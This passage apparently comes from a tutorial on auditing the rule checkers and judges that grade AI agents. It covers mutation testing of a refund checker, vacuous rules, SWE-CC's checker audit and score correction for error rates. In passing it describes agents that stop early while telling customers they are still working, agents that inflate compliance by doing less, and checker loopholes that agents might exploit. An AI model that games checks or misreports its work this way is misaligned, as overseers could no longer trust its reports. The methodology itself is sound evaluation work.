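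The researchers changed numbers by 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 1.01, 1.1, 2 and 10 times the permitted difference. The checker should pass a change of 0.99 times that difference and fail one of 1.01 times. Other edits produced plausible output with a deeper fault, for example by ignoring one of the inputs or using the correct answer to a different problem. After the researchers adjusted the checker in response to these tests, the final version made no mistakes on 35,873 cases.

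That perfect score comes from the same kinds of cases the researchers had used for the adjustments. They then froze the checker and tested it on 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, including some new kinds of edits. It accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. The overall error rate was below 1%, but all six false rejections were among the 24 valid geometric shapes, a quarter of that group. In each, the surface was the same but the pattern of triangles describing it was different.

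Li and colleagues also had people review 200 of the new cases without seeing the expected answers. The reviewers disagreed with four of the labels. Measured against the reviewers' final judgements, the checker wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid ones.

In the refund set, a skipped check is easier to catch than a check on the wrong order, where every expected event is present and only one number is wrong. A refund of $200.01 tests the limit much more closely than one of $5,000. An auditor who needs more cases should add violations that are nearly compliant and valid trajectories that look slightly suspicious.

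It also matters who designs the test cases. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) study agents in applications whose data change during a task, such as an insurance limit that drops before the agent approves a claim. Their evaluation software decides whether the record of a run is sound and whether the agent succeeded. They tested it on damaged records, such as ones in which the limit changed before the agent had seen the old value.

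In one test, GPT-6 designed cases from excerpts of the rules without seeing the code, and the researchers built them. In another, an agent using Google's Gemini command-line tool designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. The researchers ran that program without reading it.

| | Designed by GPT-6, built by the researchers | Designed and built by the Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|
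| Damaged records caught | 24 of 26 | 25 of 39 |
| Damaged records counted as clean | 0 of 26 | 12 of 39 |
| Damaged records caught by simple log checks | 19 of 26 | 4 of 39 |
| Sound records rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |

The software looks excellent on the first set and mediocre on the second. The baseline, a set of simple log checks, fell from 73% to 10%, so the second set must have been much harder or its labels less reliable. After seeing the results, Kadu and colleagues disputed 19 of the expected verdicts in the second set. They kept the original figures, but nobody can tell how many of the errors came from the software and how many from the labels. An auditor can avoid this by having an outsider design the cases and then agreeing on every label with the policy's owner before running the checker.

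Even careful edits may not resemble the mistakes that agents make. Mohammadi's edited runs include 50 in which the agent stops early and tells the customer it is still looking into the request. In a later rerun, the evaluator that checks every step caught 44 of them. Of the 60 conversations in which a model controlled the agent, 13 ended too early, and the same evaluator caught only six. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a solution. People should therefore add real violations from the shop's own records to the test set as they find them.

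### Thirty-three cases for an airline policy

A small set of handwritten tests can find an omission that hundreds of ordinary conversations don't reveal. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had a model turn tau2-bench's airline policy into 16 rules that block forbidden actions. They wrote 33 test cases by hand, and the rules gave the right verdict on 32. The rules failed the other case because the model had left out the policy's ban on paying for a flight change with a travel certificate.

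The model's rules, despite the missing rule, gave the same verdicts as a version the researchers had checked by hand when both were run on 200 recorded conversations that came with the benchmark. Presumably no agent in those conversations had tried to pay for a change with a certificate, but an agent in training might.

The researchers also checked whether the rules were too strict by running them on the benchmark's reference solutions. The rules blocked none of the 49 correct actions in the tasks used for their experiments. This test takes little effort if a company already has examples of good work, but it relies on those examples being right. An earlier version of the rules blocked the cancellation of a reservation if the customer had already flown part of it. The researchers removed that restriction because some reference solutions broke it, and such a cancellation is now the expected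 outcome in one of the 33 cases. However, He and colleagues read the same policy as requiring the agent to confirm that no flight has flown before any cancellation. When an example and the policy conflict, the owner should decide which one to correct.

A good result applies only to the version tested. Zhang and colleagues had a model translate the policy again, using the vocabulary from before their corrections. The new rules passed 28 of the 33 cases. Two of the five failures came from the old vocabulary, and two came from rules about the cheapest tickets that were stricter than before. In the fifth, the rules failed to block an action on a reservation that was already cancelled. Although they passed most of the cases, these rules blocked 10 of the 49 correct actions. A company that regenerates its checkers whenever the policy changes needs to rerun every case each time, including those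 the previous version passed.

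## Planting faults in the checker to test the audit

Besides editing trajectories to test the checker, an auditor can damage the checker on purpose to find out whether the tests or the reviewers detect it. Programmers call this *mutation testing* and have used it since the 1970s to measure how good their tests are. A *mutant* is a copy of the checker with one small deliberate change. If a test trajectory gets a different verdict from the mutant than from the original, it *kills* the mutant. If no trajectory does, the mutant *survives*, and the tests would have missed the same fault in the real checker.

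### Why small changes are enough

Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace mutation testing to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. Nobody can list all the ways a program might be wrong, but software can easily generate every version that differs from it by one small change. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, gave a reason to think that these versions are enough. They observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the *coupling effect*. In later experiments by Offutt, summarized by Jia and Harman, tests that killed the mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three.

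For example, the first draft of the refund checker has two errors that the corrected version fixes. It accepts a check on any order, and it ignores the check's result. Any trajectory that exposes a checker with only one of these errors also exposes the draft, because the draft passes everything that checker would pass.

Mutation testing also assumes that the program is already nearly correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues justify this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* by assuming that a competent programmer who understood the task wrote the program. That assumption is less safe when a model writes a checker from an unclear policy. Dropping a condition takes one small edit, but adding up all refunds on an order requires a running total, which no single edit to `> 200` can produce. The auditor has to write mutants with larger changes like this by hand.

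### Six mutants of the refund checker

Here is the checker for the original refund rule, with both translation errors corrected:

```python
def check_refund_rule(trajectory):
    refunds = [i for i, e in enumerate(trajectory)
               if e.tool == "issue_refund" and e.args["amount"] > 200]
    if not refunds:
        return "not applicable"

    for i in refunds:
        order   = trajectory[i].args["order"]
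        earlier = trajectory[:i]
        checked = any(e.tool == "check_eligibility"
                      and e.args["order"] == order
                      and e.result == "eligible" for e in earlier)
        confirmed = any(customer_says_yes(e) for e in earlier)
        if not (checked and confirmed):
            return "violated"
    return "satisfied"
```

Suppose the auditor has five test trajectories, and the checker gets all of them right:

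| | Trajectory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent checks order 17, the tool returns "eligible", the customer agrees, and the agent refunds $250 on order 17 | satisfied |
| B | As A, but the agent skips the check | violated |
| C | As A, but the agent checks only order 16, which is eligible | violated |
| D | As A, but the tool returns "not eligible" | violated |
| E | The agent issues no refund | not applicable |

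A rule for making mutants is a *mutation operator*. Six operators give these results:

| Operator | Change to the checker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn "more than" into "at least" | `> 200` becomes `>= 200` | Survives |
| Drop a condition | Delete `e.result == "eligible"` | D kills it |
| Turn "before" into "at any time" | Look for the customer's "yes" in the whole trajectory | Survives |
| Widen the selected cases | Delete the $200 limit | Survives |
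| Match any order | Delete the comparison of order numbers | C kills it |
| Turn "and" into "or" | Require `checked or confirmed` | B, C and D kill it |

The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that some trajectory could kill. Here it is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

Two of the survivors change the limit, and the suite can't detect this because every refund in it is for $250. The auditor can add a trajectory in which the agent refunds exactly $200 without checking the order. The correct verdict is "not applicable", but the "at least" mutant and the mutant with no limit both return "violated", so this trajectory kills both. A second trajectory, in which the customer agrees only after the refund, kills the last survivor and brings the score to 100%.

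A $50 refund without a check would have killed the mutant with no limit but not the "at least" mutant. The score would have risen to 67% with the boundary still untested. Any trajectory that kills the "at least" mutant also kills the one with no limit, so the no-limit mutant is redundant. Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation Testing Advances*, warn that redundant mutants inflate the score and make it hard to interpret.

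Policies with exceptions need another operator, which removes the exception. For a rule that applies "unless a manager has approved the refund", the mutant would ignore approvals. To kill it, the suite needs a trajectory in which a manager approves the refund and the agent skips something the rule would otherwise require.

General-purpose tools can produce most of these changes. Papadakis and colleagues describe five operators that researchers usually treat as the minimum, including ones that replace one comparison with another, a comparison with "true", or "and" with "or". These five operators generate every mutant above except the change from "before" to "at any time", so an auditor who uses a standard tool should add operators for the order of events.

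### Why a mutant survives

A trajectory kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters some internal result, and the altered result changes the verdict.

Trajectory E contains no refund, so it never reaches the comparison that the "at least" mutant changes. Trajectory A reaches it, but 250 is both more than 200 and at least 200, so the comparison gives the same result. Suppose another trajectory contains a $250 refund and a $200 refund, and the agent carries out every step for both. The mutant then selects two refunds instead of one, but the verdict is still "satisfied".

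Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, use a model with a fourth condition, that the test must check what changed. In their example, a customer with $10 in a digital wallet pays a $10 subscription fee. The program should end the membership only if the balance is below zero, but a mutant also ends it at zero. The test confirms that the payment succeeded and the wallet is empty, but it passes because it doesn't check the membership. A refund test has the same weakness if it only checks whether the checker reported a violation. When the agent handles a $200 refund correctly, the "at least" mutant returns "satisfied" instead of "not applicable", and such a test misses the difference because neither result is a violation.

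Du and colleagues measured each stage for more than 43,000 mutants of ten open-source projects. When a test reached the changed code, the change altered the program's internal state in 64% to 94% of runs. In 85% to 93% of those runs, the difference lasted until the end of the test, but the tests often failed to check for it. They estimated that 18.5% to 89.4% of the surviving mutants could have been killed with information already available at that point.

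A policy checker could return its reasons along with its verdict, naming the refund and each condition that failed. Suppose an agent issues a refund but skips both the eligibility check and the confirmation. A mutant that drops one of these conditions still returns "violated" because the other condition fails, so a test that compares only verdicts misses it. A test that also compares reasons detects the mutant because one reason is missing.

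### A suite that missed half of an outsider's mutants

Developers often validate a test suite by showing that it accepts a program they believe is correct and rejects one they know is broken. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) tested how much this proves. The paper's suite checked the part of an agent's chat interface that rebuilds each conversation from events, which can arrive twice, late or out of order.

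The correct version passed all 11 checks, and a version with six kinds of fault failed eight. But a mutant missing only the step for recognizing repeated events also passed all 11. The interface had a second safeguard, which ignored any event whose sequence number was not higher than the last. All the repeated events in the tests had sequence numbers, so this safeguard stopped them even with the step removed. A suite that catches a badly broken version can therefore still miss a slightly broken one. The coupling effect doesn't rule this out, because it only means that tests that catch simple faults tend to catch complex ones too.

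Xu and Tao added a twelfth check to close this gap and then froze the suite. An outside reader, who knew the system's description and the titles of the checks but not the test inputs, proposed ten new mutants. The suite killed five. The other five survived for these reasons:

| Surviving mutant | What the tests lacked | Did the internal state change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores capital letters when comparing session names | Two names that differ only in capitals | No |
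| Lets an update with the same version number undo a finished status | An update with an equal version number | No |
| Lets an acknowledgment overwrite a fuller status | An acknowledgment that arrives last | No |
| Recognizes repeats of messages only, not of other events | A repeat of another kind of event | Yes |
| Remembers only the latest event when looking for repeats | A repeat that arrives after a different event | Yes |

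For the first three, the mutant and the original did exactly the same thing in the test runs, so no stricter check of those runs could have helped. The last two changed the internal state, so a check that examined it would have killed them.

To repair the suite, the researchers listed seven ways inputs could differ and found that the tests covered only two. They wrote down which surviving mutant each missing kind of input should catch, then added one input of each kind and reused the existing checks. The new tests caught all five mutants as predicted. This shows that the diagnosis was right, but the new suite might still miss other mutants. The original 50% also isn't an estimate for ordinary faults, because the outsider was looking for gaps.

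The same approach reveals gaps in the ten refund trajectories used earlier to test the first draft. They vary the amount, the order, the result of the check and the time of the confirmation. But the agent never checks an order after refunding it, and no trajectory contains two large refunds, so two mutants survive all ten. One accepts a late eligibility check, and the other examines only the first large refund. A trajectory in which the agent refunds $250 on order 17 and then checks that order would kill the first mutant. A trajectory in which the agent handles a $250 refund on order 17 correctly and then refunds $300 on order 18 without checking that order would kill the second.

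### Faults that suit the verifier

It also matters who chooses the operators. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models turn written access policies into a graph of permissions, prohibitions, group memberships and automatic responses. A verifier then compares the graph with the policy's sentences and looks for contradictions and other defects. The researchers planted faults in the graphs from four policy documents to test the verifier.

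The first eight mutation operators each targeted one of the verifier's own checks. They removed a permission, added an unrelated one, changed the permitted action, contradicted a prohibition, reversed a permission's direction, turned a permission into a prohibition, duplicated a permission, or deleted the response that should follow an event. In the original runs, the verifier detected 855 of 918 mutants (93.1%).

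Sixty of the 63 misses were unrelated permissions that the researchers had added to two of the graphs. The verifier built its tests from the policy's sentences, so a permission that came from no sentence had no test. The researchers then required every permission to cite at least one sentence. In those two graphs, detection of this fault rose from 0% to 100%, and the overall rate reached 915 of 918 (99.7%). The other three missed mutants all damaged a permission that the verifier had already flagged, so its results didn't change.

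Habib and colleagues recognized that testing the verifier on faults designed around its checks favours it, so they created four more mutation operators from mistakes their system had made. The mutants from these operators kept their citations.

| Fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Confuses a user role with a resource | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| Attaches the permitted action to a neighbouring resource | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
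| Grants access to a whole group of resources instead of one | 11 of 120 (9.2%) |
| Turns a permission into a group membership | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |

The verifier almost always missed the third fault, which is also one of the most dangerous. In a medical system, for example, it can turn access to a patient's ID number into access to the whole patient record, including the password and security question. The user can still see the ID number, as the policy requires, so a test of that permission passes. Testing whether the same user can see the password would catch the fault, but there is nothing about passwords in the policy sentence that grants access to the ID number to prompt that test.

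A simple extra check flagged permissions whose source sentence named something more specific than the permission did. It flagged 114 of the 120 faults of this kind, but also 2.3% to 5.3% of the sound permissions, so a person has to review the results.

An auditor of policy checkers can keep a list of the mistakes that models have made in earlier checkers and turn each into a mutation operator. Each condition in a checker could also cite the policy wording that justifies it. This would expose invented conditions, though a citation doesn't prove that the cited wording supports the condition.

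### Mutants that no test can kill

Some mutants, called *equivalent mutants*, always give the same verdict as the original. For example, a mutant of the refund checker might search `trajectory[:i + 1]` instead of `trajectory[:i]`. The search then includes the refund itself, but a refund is neither an eligibility check nor a message from the customer, so the verdict never changes.

Equivalent mutants lower the score even when the tests are good. If the auditor counts this one along with the six above, the improved suite scores 6 out of 7, or 86%, and no further test can raise it. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), excluding one equivalent mutant out of four raises the score from 25% to 33%. Jia and Harman report that experiments have found 10% to 40% of mutants to be equivalent.

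If the checker is a logical formula, a solver can look for a trajectory on which the mutant and the original differ, just as it does for two readings of a policy. If it finds one, that trajectory is a new test that kills the mutant. If it proves none exists, the auditor can drop the mutant from the count. As before, the solver should compare the preconditions separately. Amster and colleagues similarly used provers to confirm that their harmless rewrites preserved meaning.

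The solver needs background facts here too. For the mutant that counts the refund among the earlier events, it needs the fact that a refund and an eligibility check can't be the same event. Without that fact, it may report a difference based on a step that is both.

No program can identify every equivalent mutant of every program. Jia and Harman report experiments in which a method based on constraint solving recognized about 48% of the equivalent mutants in 11 programs. Policy checkers are usually short, which should make the task easier. If the checker is written in Python, the auditor again has to rely on running the original and the mutant on many short trajectories.

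Auditors shouldn't dismiss a surviving mutant just because it looks harmless. If every conversation in the shop's records concerns a single order, the "any order" mutant gives the same verdicts as the original on all of them. The difference will matter when a customer asks about two orders at once.

### Rules that never apply

A checker can also pass every trajectory because its precondition never holds. Suppose the shop renames its refund tool from `issue_refund` to `refund_order`, and nobody updates the checker. The checker then returns "not applicable" for every new conversation and reports no violations. The test suite still passes because its trajectories use the old name.

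Logicians call a rule that holds only for such a reason *vacuous*. As Ben-David and Kupferman explain in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, most methods for detecting vacuity mutate the rule and examine the effect. For a policy rule of the form "always, if P, then Q", the auditor can replace Q with "false":

```
original:  G (P → Q)
mutant:    G (P → false)
```

The mutant is the formula "P never happens." If it is true of all 1,000 recorded conversations, the rule never applied to any of them. Huang's second formula checks directly whether a rule ever applied. Unlike ordinary mutation testing, this test should use real trajectories, because it is meant to show whether the checker recognizes what agents actually do.

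The method also works for individual conditions. For example, the auditor can replace `confirmed` with "true" and rerun the checker on the recorded conversations. If no verdict changes, the agents may always have asked the customer, or `customer_says_yes` may be accepting every message as a "yes".

Many such findings are harmless. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users don't consider every vacuous result a problem. For example, a rule about refunds above $10,000 may not apply for months. To tell whether a finding is harmless, the auditor can check a separate source, such as the shop's payment records. If they show 40 refunds above $200 and the checker found none, the precondition is wrong.

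### Showing mutants to reviewers

Mutants can also supply the known faults for testing describers, judges and human reviewers, and equivalent mutants can serve as the correct checkers in the set. If the blind description of the "at least" mutant mentions only "refunds over $200", the describer has left out the fault. If it mentions "refunds of $200 or more" and the reviewer approves it, the reviewer has missed the fault.

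The auditor should record separately which mutants the tests killed and which ones the reviewers caught, because reading and testing can miss different faults. Baker and Habli, whose results Papadakis and colleagues summarize, used mutation testing on two safety-critical systems and found test shortfalls that manual review and standard coverage measures had missed. Mutants that get past both the tests and the reviewers are the most urgent to deal with.

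### When the mutant is right

Mutation testing uses the original checker as the standard for judging each mutant. A programmer usually has some reason to trust the original, but an auditor is still trying to find out whether it is right.

One mutant, which looks only at the most recent check of the refunded order, survives all ten refund trajectories. To kill it, the auditor needs a case in which the agent checks order 17 twice, gets "eligible" and then "not eligible", and refunds $250 anyway. The corrected checker returns "satisfied" because it finds the earlier "eligible", while the mutant returns "violated". The owner would presumably consider "violated" correct, since the agent's latest information was that the order wasn't eligible. If so, the checker needs another repair, even though it passed every test.

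*Fault-Based Testing* describes a similar surprise with a program that converts line endings in text files. One of the writers had used the program regularly and believed it was correct. A file with mixed line endings should have killed one of the mutants but didn't, because the original program produced the same wrong output. The writers discovered the fault only while preparing the chapter.

In both examples, the attempt to kill a mutant exposed a fault in the original. Mutation testing won't always do this, because a suite based on a misreading can kill every mutant. Suppose the owner wants the $200 limit to apply to the total refunded on an order, but nobody has asked. The auditor assumes it applies to each refund and includes a trajectory with two unchecked $150 refunds on order 17, labelled "not applicable". A mutant that adds up the refunds returns "violated", so the suite kills it.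 This raises the score, even though the mutant is the checker the owner wanted.

The same thing happens when a model writes the tests from the checker's code. Given the first draft of the refund checker, the model could label a check on order 16 and a refund on order 17 as "satisfied" because the code returns that. The suite would then kill the corrected version along with the faulty mutants. A high score shows that the tests detect changes in this checker's behavior, whether or not that behavior matches the policy.

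## Deciding whether the checker is fit for grading

After the tests, mutants and reviews, the auditor has a list of repaired faults, remaining doubts and cases that nobody could settle. Someone then has to decide whether the checker can grade agents. An imperfect checker can still be fit for grading, but people need to know how often it is wrong, in which direction, and how its mistakes affect the scores.

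### An audit of 823 checkers

Dang and colleagues audited the checkers in this way for SWE-CC, their benchmark of how well coding agents follow the contribution rules of 12 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' documentation. A checker could verify compliance with 989 of these from an agent's run, and 823 of those were mandatory. The same model then wrote a Python checker for each of the 823, with an average length of 43 lines.

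The model also wrote 2,603 test cases. For 767 of the checkers, the cases included at least one that obeys the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. The other 56 checkers could not have all three. For example, 29 of them needed evidence that the runs don't contain, such as the results of a full test suite. Checkers that failed any of their cases went back for correction.

Two people with software engineering experience then reviewed 150 of the checkers. They worked separately, without seeing each other's labels or the results of an earlier review by Claude Opus 5. They answered four questions about each checker:

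1. Does the code match the quoted sentence, without being stricter or looser?
2. Does the precondition select the right cases?
3. Does the checker give the right verdict on its test cases, and on any realistic case the reviewer can think of?
4. Is the checker's label, "exact" or "approximate", correct?

Reviewers had to reject any checker they were unsure about. One reviewer accepted 135 checkers and the other accepted 128. The sample over-represents small projects. After adjusting for this, Dang and colleagues estimate an acceptance rate of 87.2% for the whole benchmark, with a 95% interval from 82.1% to 92.3%. The estimate is 83.7% if both reviewers must accept a checker.

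None of the 150 checkers had failed any of its own test cases, so the tests did not reveal the faults that the reviewers found. As in VerifierBench, the same model had written both the checkers and the tests. The guide the model followed says that such tests "PIN your reading of the sentence; they do not VALIDATE it".

Most of the remaining faults were preconditions that selected too much, which can penalize an agent for work the rule doesn't cover. For example, the checker for a scikit-learn rule about "estimators" treats any new class with a `fit` method as an estimator, but other classes can have one too. Preconditions can also select too little. For a rule against force-pushing code, the guide tells the model to select every push, because a checker that selects only forced pushes can never record a compliant push.

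Dang and colleagues did not correct or remove any checkers after the review. By their estimate, about 105 of the 823 checkers (13%) are faulty, with an interval of 63 to 147. The share of wrong verdicts could be higher or lower than 13%, since a faulty checker may be right about most runs and some checkers apply far more often than others. The reviewers don't maintain these projects, so they could judge whether the code matches the text but not what the maintainers meant by the text.

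The guidelines allow about five minutes per checker, which comes to 12.5 hours per reviewer for the sample. A company with 50 rules could have someone review all the checkers in about four hours.

### Exact, approximate and withheld verdicts

An *exact* checker decides its rule directly, for example by counting the characters in a commit message. An *approximate* checker relies on a visible sign of what the rule requires. SWE-CC has 294 exact checkers and 529 approximate ones. One approximate checker tests Django's rule that commit messages be in the past tense by looking for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched the researchers' reading on 99.6% of 3,661 real commits. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it accepted the word "Fixed" in a ticket reference although the description after it was not in the past tense.

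An approximate checker can therefore be very accurate, but somebody has to measure its accuracy. The comments in each approximate checker state which sign it uses and which way it can err. The refund checker needs a comment like this too, because `customer_says_yes` also relies on signs.

Dang and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the exact checkers. No agent's compliance rate changed by more than 4.7 percentage points, but the order of the agents did change. These are the results for agents that received the rules in a file and ran in the program mini-SWE-agent:

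| Model | All 823 checkers | 294 exact checkers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash drops from first place to third, so which model is best depends on which checkers are included. The drop doesn't prove that the approximate checkers are wrong, since the two columns cover different rules and a model may be better at some rules than others.

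SWE-CC's checkers can also *withhold* a verdict if a rule applies but the run lacks the evidence to decide it. For example, a project may require a new test to fail on the old code, but the stored run may not show whether it did. The rule still counts as applicable, but the compliance rate leaves it out. In the category "code and quality", the compliance rate covers only the 27% of applicable rules that received a verdict.

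Unlike a grader, a system that blocks actions usually needs to treat missing evidence as a failure. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks tool calls before they run and denies any call for which evidence is missing. That is sensible before an irreversible payment. But if a company reused the guard for grading, agents would lose marks for gaps in the logs.

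Another 304 of SWE-CC's rules never applied in any of the 8,000 runs. Many cover special procedures, such as retiring an old feature, whereas the tasks were all bug fixes. The runs therefore don't show whether agents would comply with these rules, and the checkers for them have not been tested on real work.

Agents can raise their compliance rate by doing less. In one example, a one-line commit triggers six rules and passes them all, scoring 100%. A fuller submission with a description and release notes triggers 24 and passes 23, scoring 96%. A report should therefore give the number of rules that applied as well as the compliance rate.

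### How errors change a score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 trajectories break a rule. A checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 90 of the violations and 45 of the 900 compliant trajectories. It would report a violation rate of 13.5% instead of 10%, and a third of its flags would be false.

The same checker does much worse when violations are rare. If only ten of the 1,000 trajectories break the rule, it flags about nine of them and about 50 compliant ones. It then reports a violation rate of 5.9% instead of the true 1%, and 85% of its flags are false.

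False alarms also add up across rules. A run in SWE-CC triggers about 23 rules on average. If each checker wrongly flagged 1% of compliant cases, independently of the others, about 21% of fully compliant runs would receive at least one false flag. A benchmark that fails a run for a single violation therefore needs every checker to have very high specificity.

### Correcting the score

If the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Let *θ* be the true violation rate and *p* the share of trajectories that the checker flags. The flags consist of detected violations and false alarms:

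```
p = sensitivity × θ  +  (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)
```

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives

```
p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ  +  (1 − specificity)
```

and solving for *θ* gives

```
θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

For the checker above, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%, which is the true rate. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval.

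The interval matters because small errors in the inputs can change the corrected violation rate a lot. Suppose the 95% specificity comes from 100 compliant test cases, of which the checker passed 95. The 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. Even if the other figures are exact, the corrected violation rate could be from 3% to 13%.

If the checker flags fewer trajectories than its false alarms alone should produce, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction with a specificity of 96.8%, and sets the result to zero whenever the flagged share is below 3.2%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film data set were negative because the specificity was estimated from only three labelled cases.

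The correction also doesn't work for a checker that detects nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a sensitivity of zero and no false alarms, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so any true rate is possible.

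### Seeded cases and real violations

The formula gives a wrong answer if the test violations don't resemble the real ones. In the earlier example of 100 large refunds, the draft refund checker flagged only eight of the 20 violations. It raised no false alarms, so the corrected rate is the flagged share, 8%, divided by the sensitivity:

| Violations used to measure sensitivity | Sensitivity | Corrected violation rate |
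|---|---|---|
| The five in the set of ten test trajectories | 60% | 13% |
| The same five and ten more skipped checks | 87% | 9% |
| The 20 real violations | 40% | 20% |

Only the last row shows how often the checker is wrong in ordinary use. Seeded cases help the auditor find faults because they can focus on difficult situations, but that focus also makes them unsuitable for estimating this rate. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar effect with an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in chatbot answers. For one type of prompt, 67% of its flags were right in a sample with many difficult answers, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

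To estimate real error rates, people have to label real trajectories, including some that the checker passed. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, they could read all 135 flagged ones and a random 100 of the other 865. Suppose they confirm 90 of the flags and find one violation among the 100. Scaling that one miss up to all 865 gives about nine missed violations, so the estimated violation rate is 9.9%. But a single miss is weak evidence, and the interval for the number missed runs from about 2 to 47, which puts the violation rate between 9% and 14%.

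### Errors that change the ranking

If a checker's error rates are the same for every agent, it is expected to rank the agents correctly as long as its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. But its errors shrink the gaps between agents. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 8.5.

The ranking of agents can change if the checker's error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A skips the eligibility check in 10 of 100 large refunds, and agent B checks the wrong order in 20 of 100. The draft refund checker gives compliance rates of 90% for A and 100% for B, but the true rates are 90% and 80%.

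Crayton gives an exact formula for this distortion. The net error for each agent or condition is its false alarms minus its missed violations, as a share of all its cases. The error in the reported gap between two agents or conditions is the difference between their net errors. A's net error is zero and B's is −20 percentage points, so the reported gap between their violation rates is wrong by 20 points. In Crayton's experiment, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.92, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt. It measured a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while a separate model judge measured only 2.3.

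*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias toward Qwen, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

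Another method, PPI++, starts with the rate that people find when they label a sample of each model's answers. It then adjusts this rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all answers and its rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When a judge is this unreliable, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most convenient result. For policy checkers, an auditor should label trajectories from each agent in the comparison, ideally on the same tasks.

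### Four choices for each rule

An audit can end differently for each rule, so one doubtful checker need not hold up the others.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | An independent reviewer accepts the code, all test verdicts are right, and labelled real trajectories show an acceptable error rate | The repaired refund checker |
| Repair and retest | A case with a settled verdict exposes a fault, and the trajectory contains what the checker needs | The draft that accepts a check on any order |
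| Send to a judge | The rule is clear enough for people to agree on, but code can't decide it reliably | "The agent must explain why it refused a refund" |
| Leave unscored | The evidence is missing, the owner hasn't decided, or nobody can state what a violation looks like | "The agent must refund approved orders promptly", with no time limit |

To decide whether code can check a rule, Dang and colleagues write down what failure would look like. If the description needs a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate", the rule isn't ready for a checker. They left such rules out of SWE-CC and chose not to use a model judge, because it might grade the same run differently on another day.

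A company may not want to leave those rules unscored, but a judge also needs an audit and access to the right evidence. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had a language model check an airline agent's bookings and cancellations before they went through. On tasks that required such an action, the agent succeeded in 26% of 104 runs. When the researchers hid the conversation from the checking model, the agent succeeded in none, presumably because the model could no longer check whether the customer had agreed.

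The score must also take the judge's findings into account. In the food-ordering system, a model judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or a fixed test failed, so all 220 passed.

Code and a judge can each check part of the same rule. For the refund rule, code can compare order numbers and add up amounts, while a judge decides whether "go ahead, I suppose" counts as a confirmation. An imperfect formalization can also guide a judge without deciding the verdict. Kang and colleagues gave their verifier a model-written checklist based on the policy. When the verifier had to block a call if any item was unmet, it blocked 60% of calls. When it could also read the policy and overrule the checklist, it blocked 44%, and more of the legitimate tasks succeeded.

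### Stakes and types of rule

The standard for accepting a checker depends on its use. If developers will train an agent on the verdicts, even a loophole that no agent has used yet is serious. The auditor should then prioritize tests with seeded violations and mutants, and an outsider should design some of them. If the scores will rank agents from different companies, the auditor should focus on whether the checker's error rates differ between agents. A team that reads every flag before acting on it can tolerate more false alarms, but it still needs to check a sample of the trajectories that passed.

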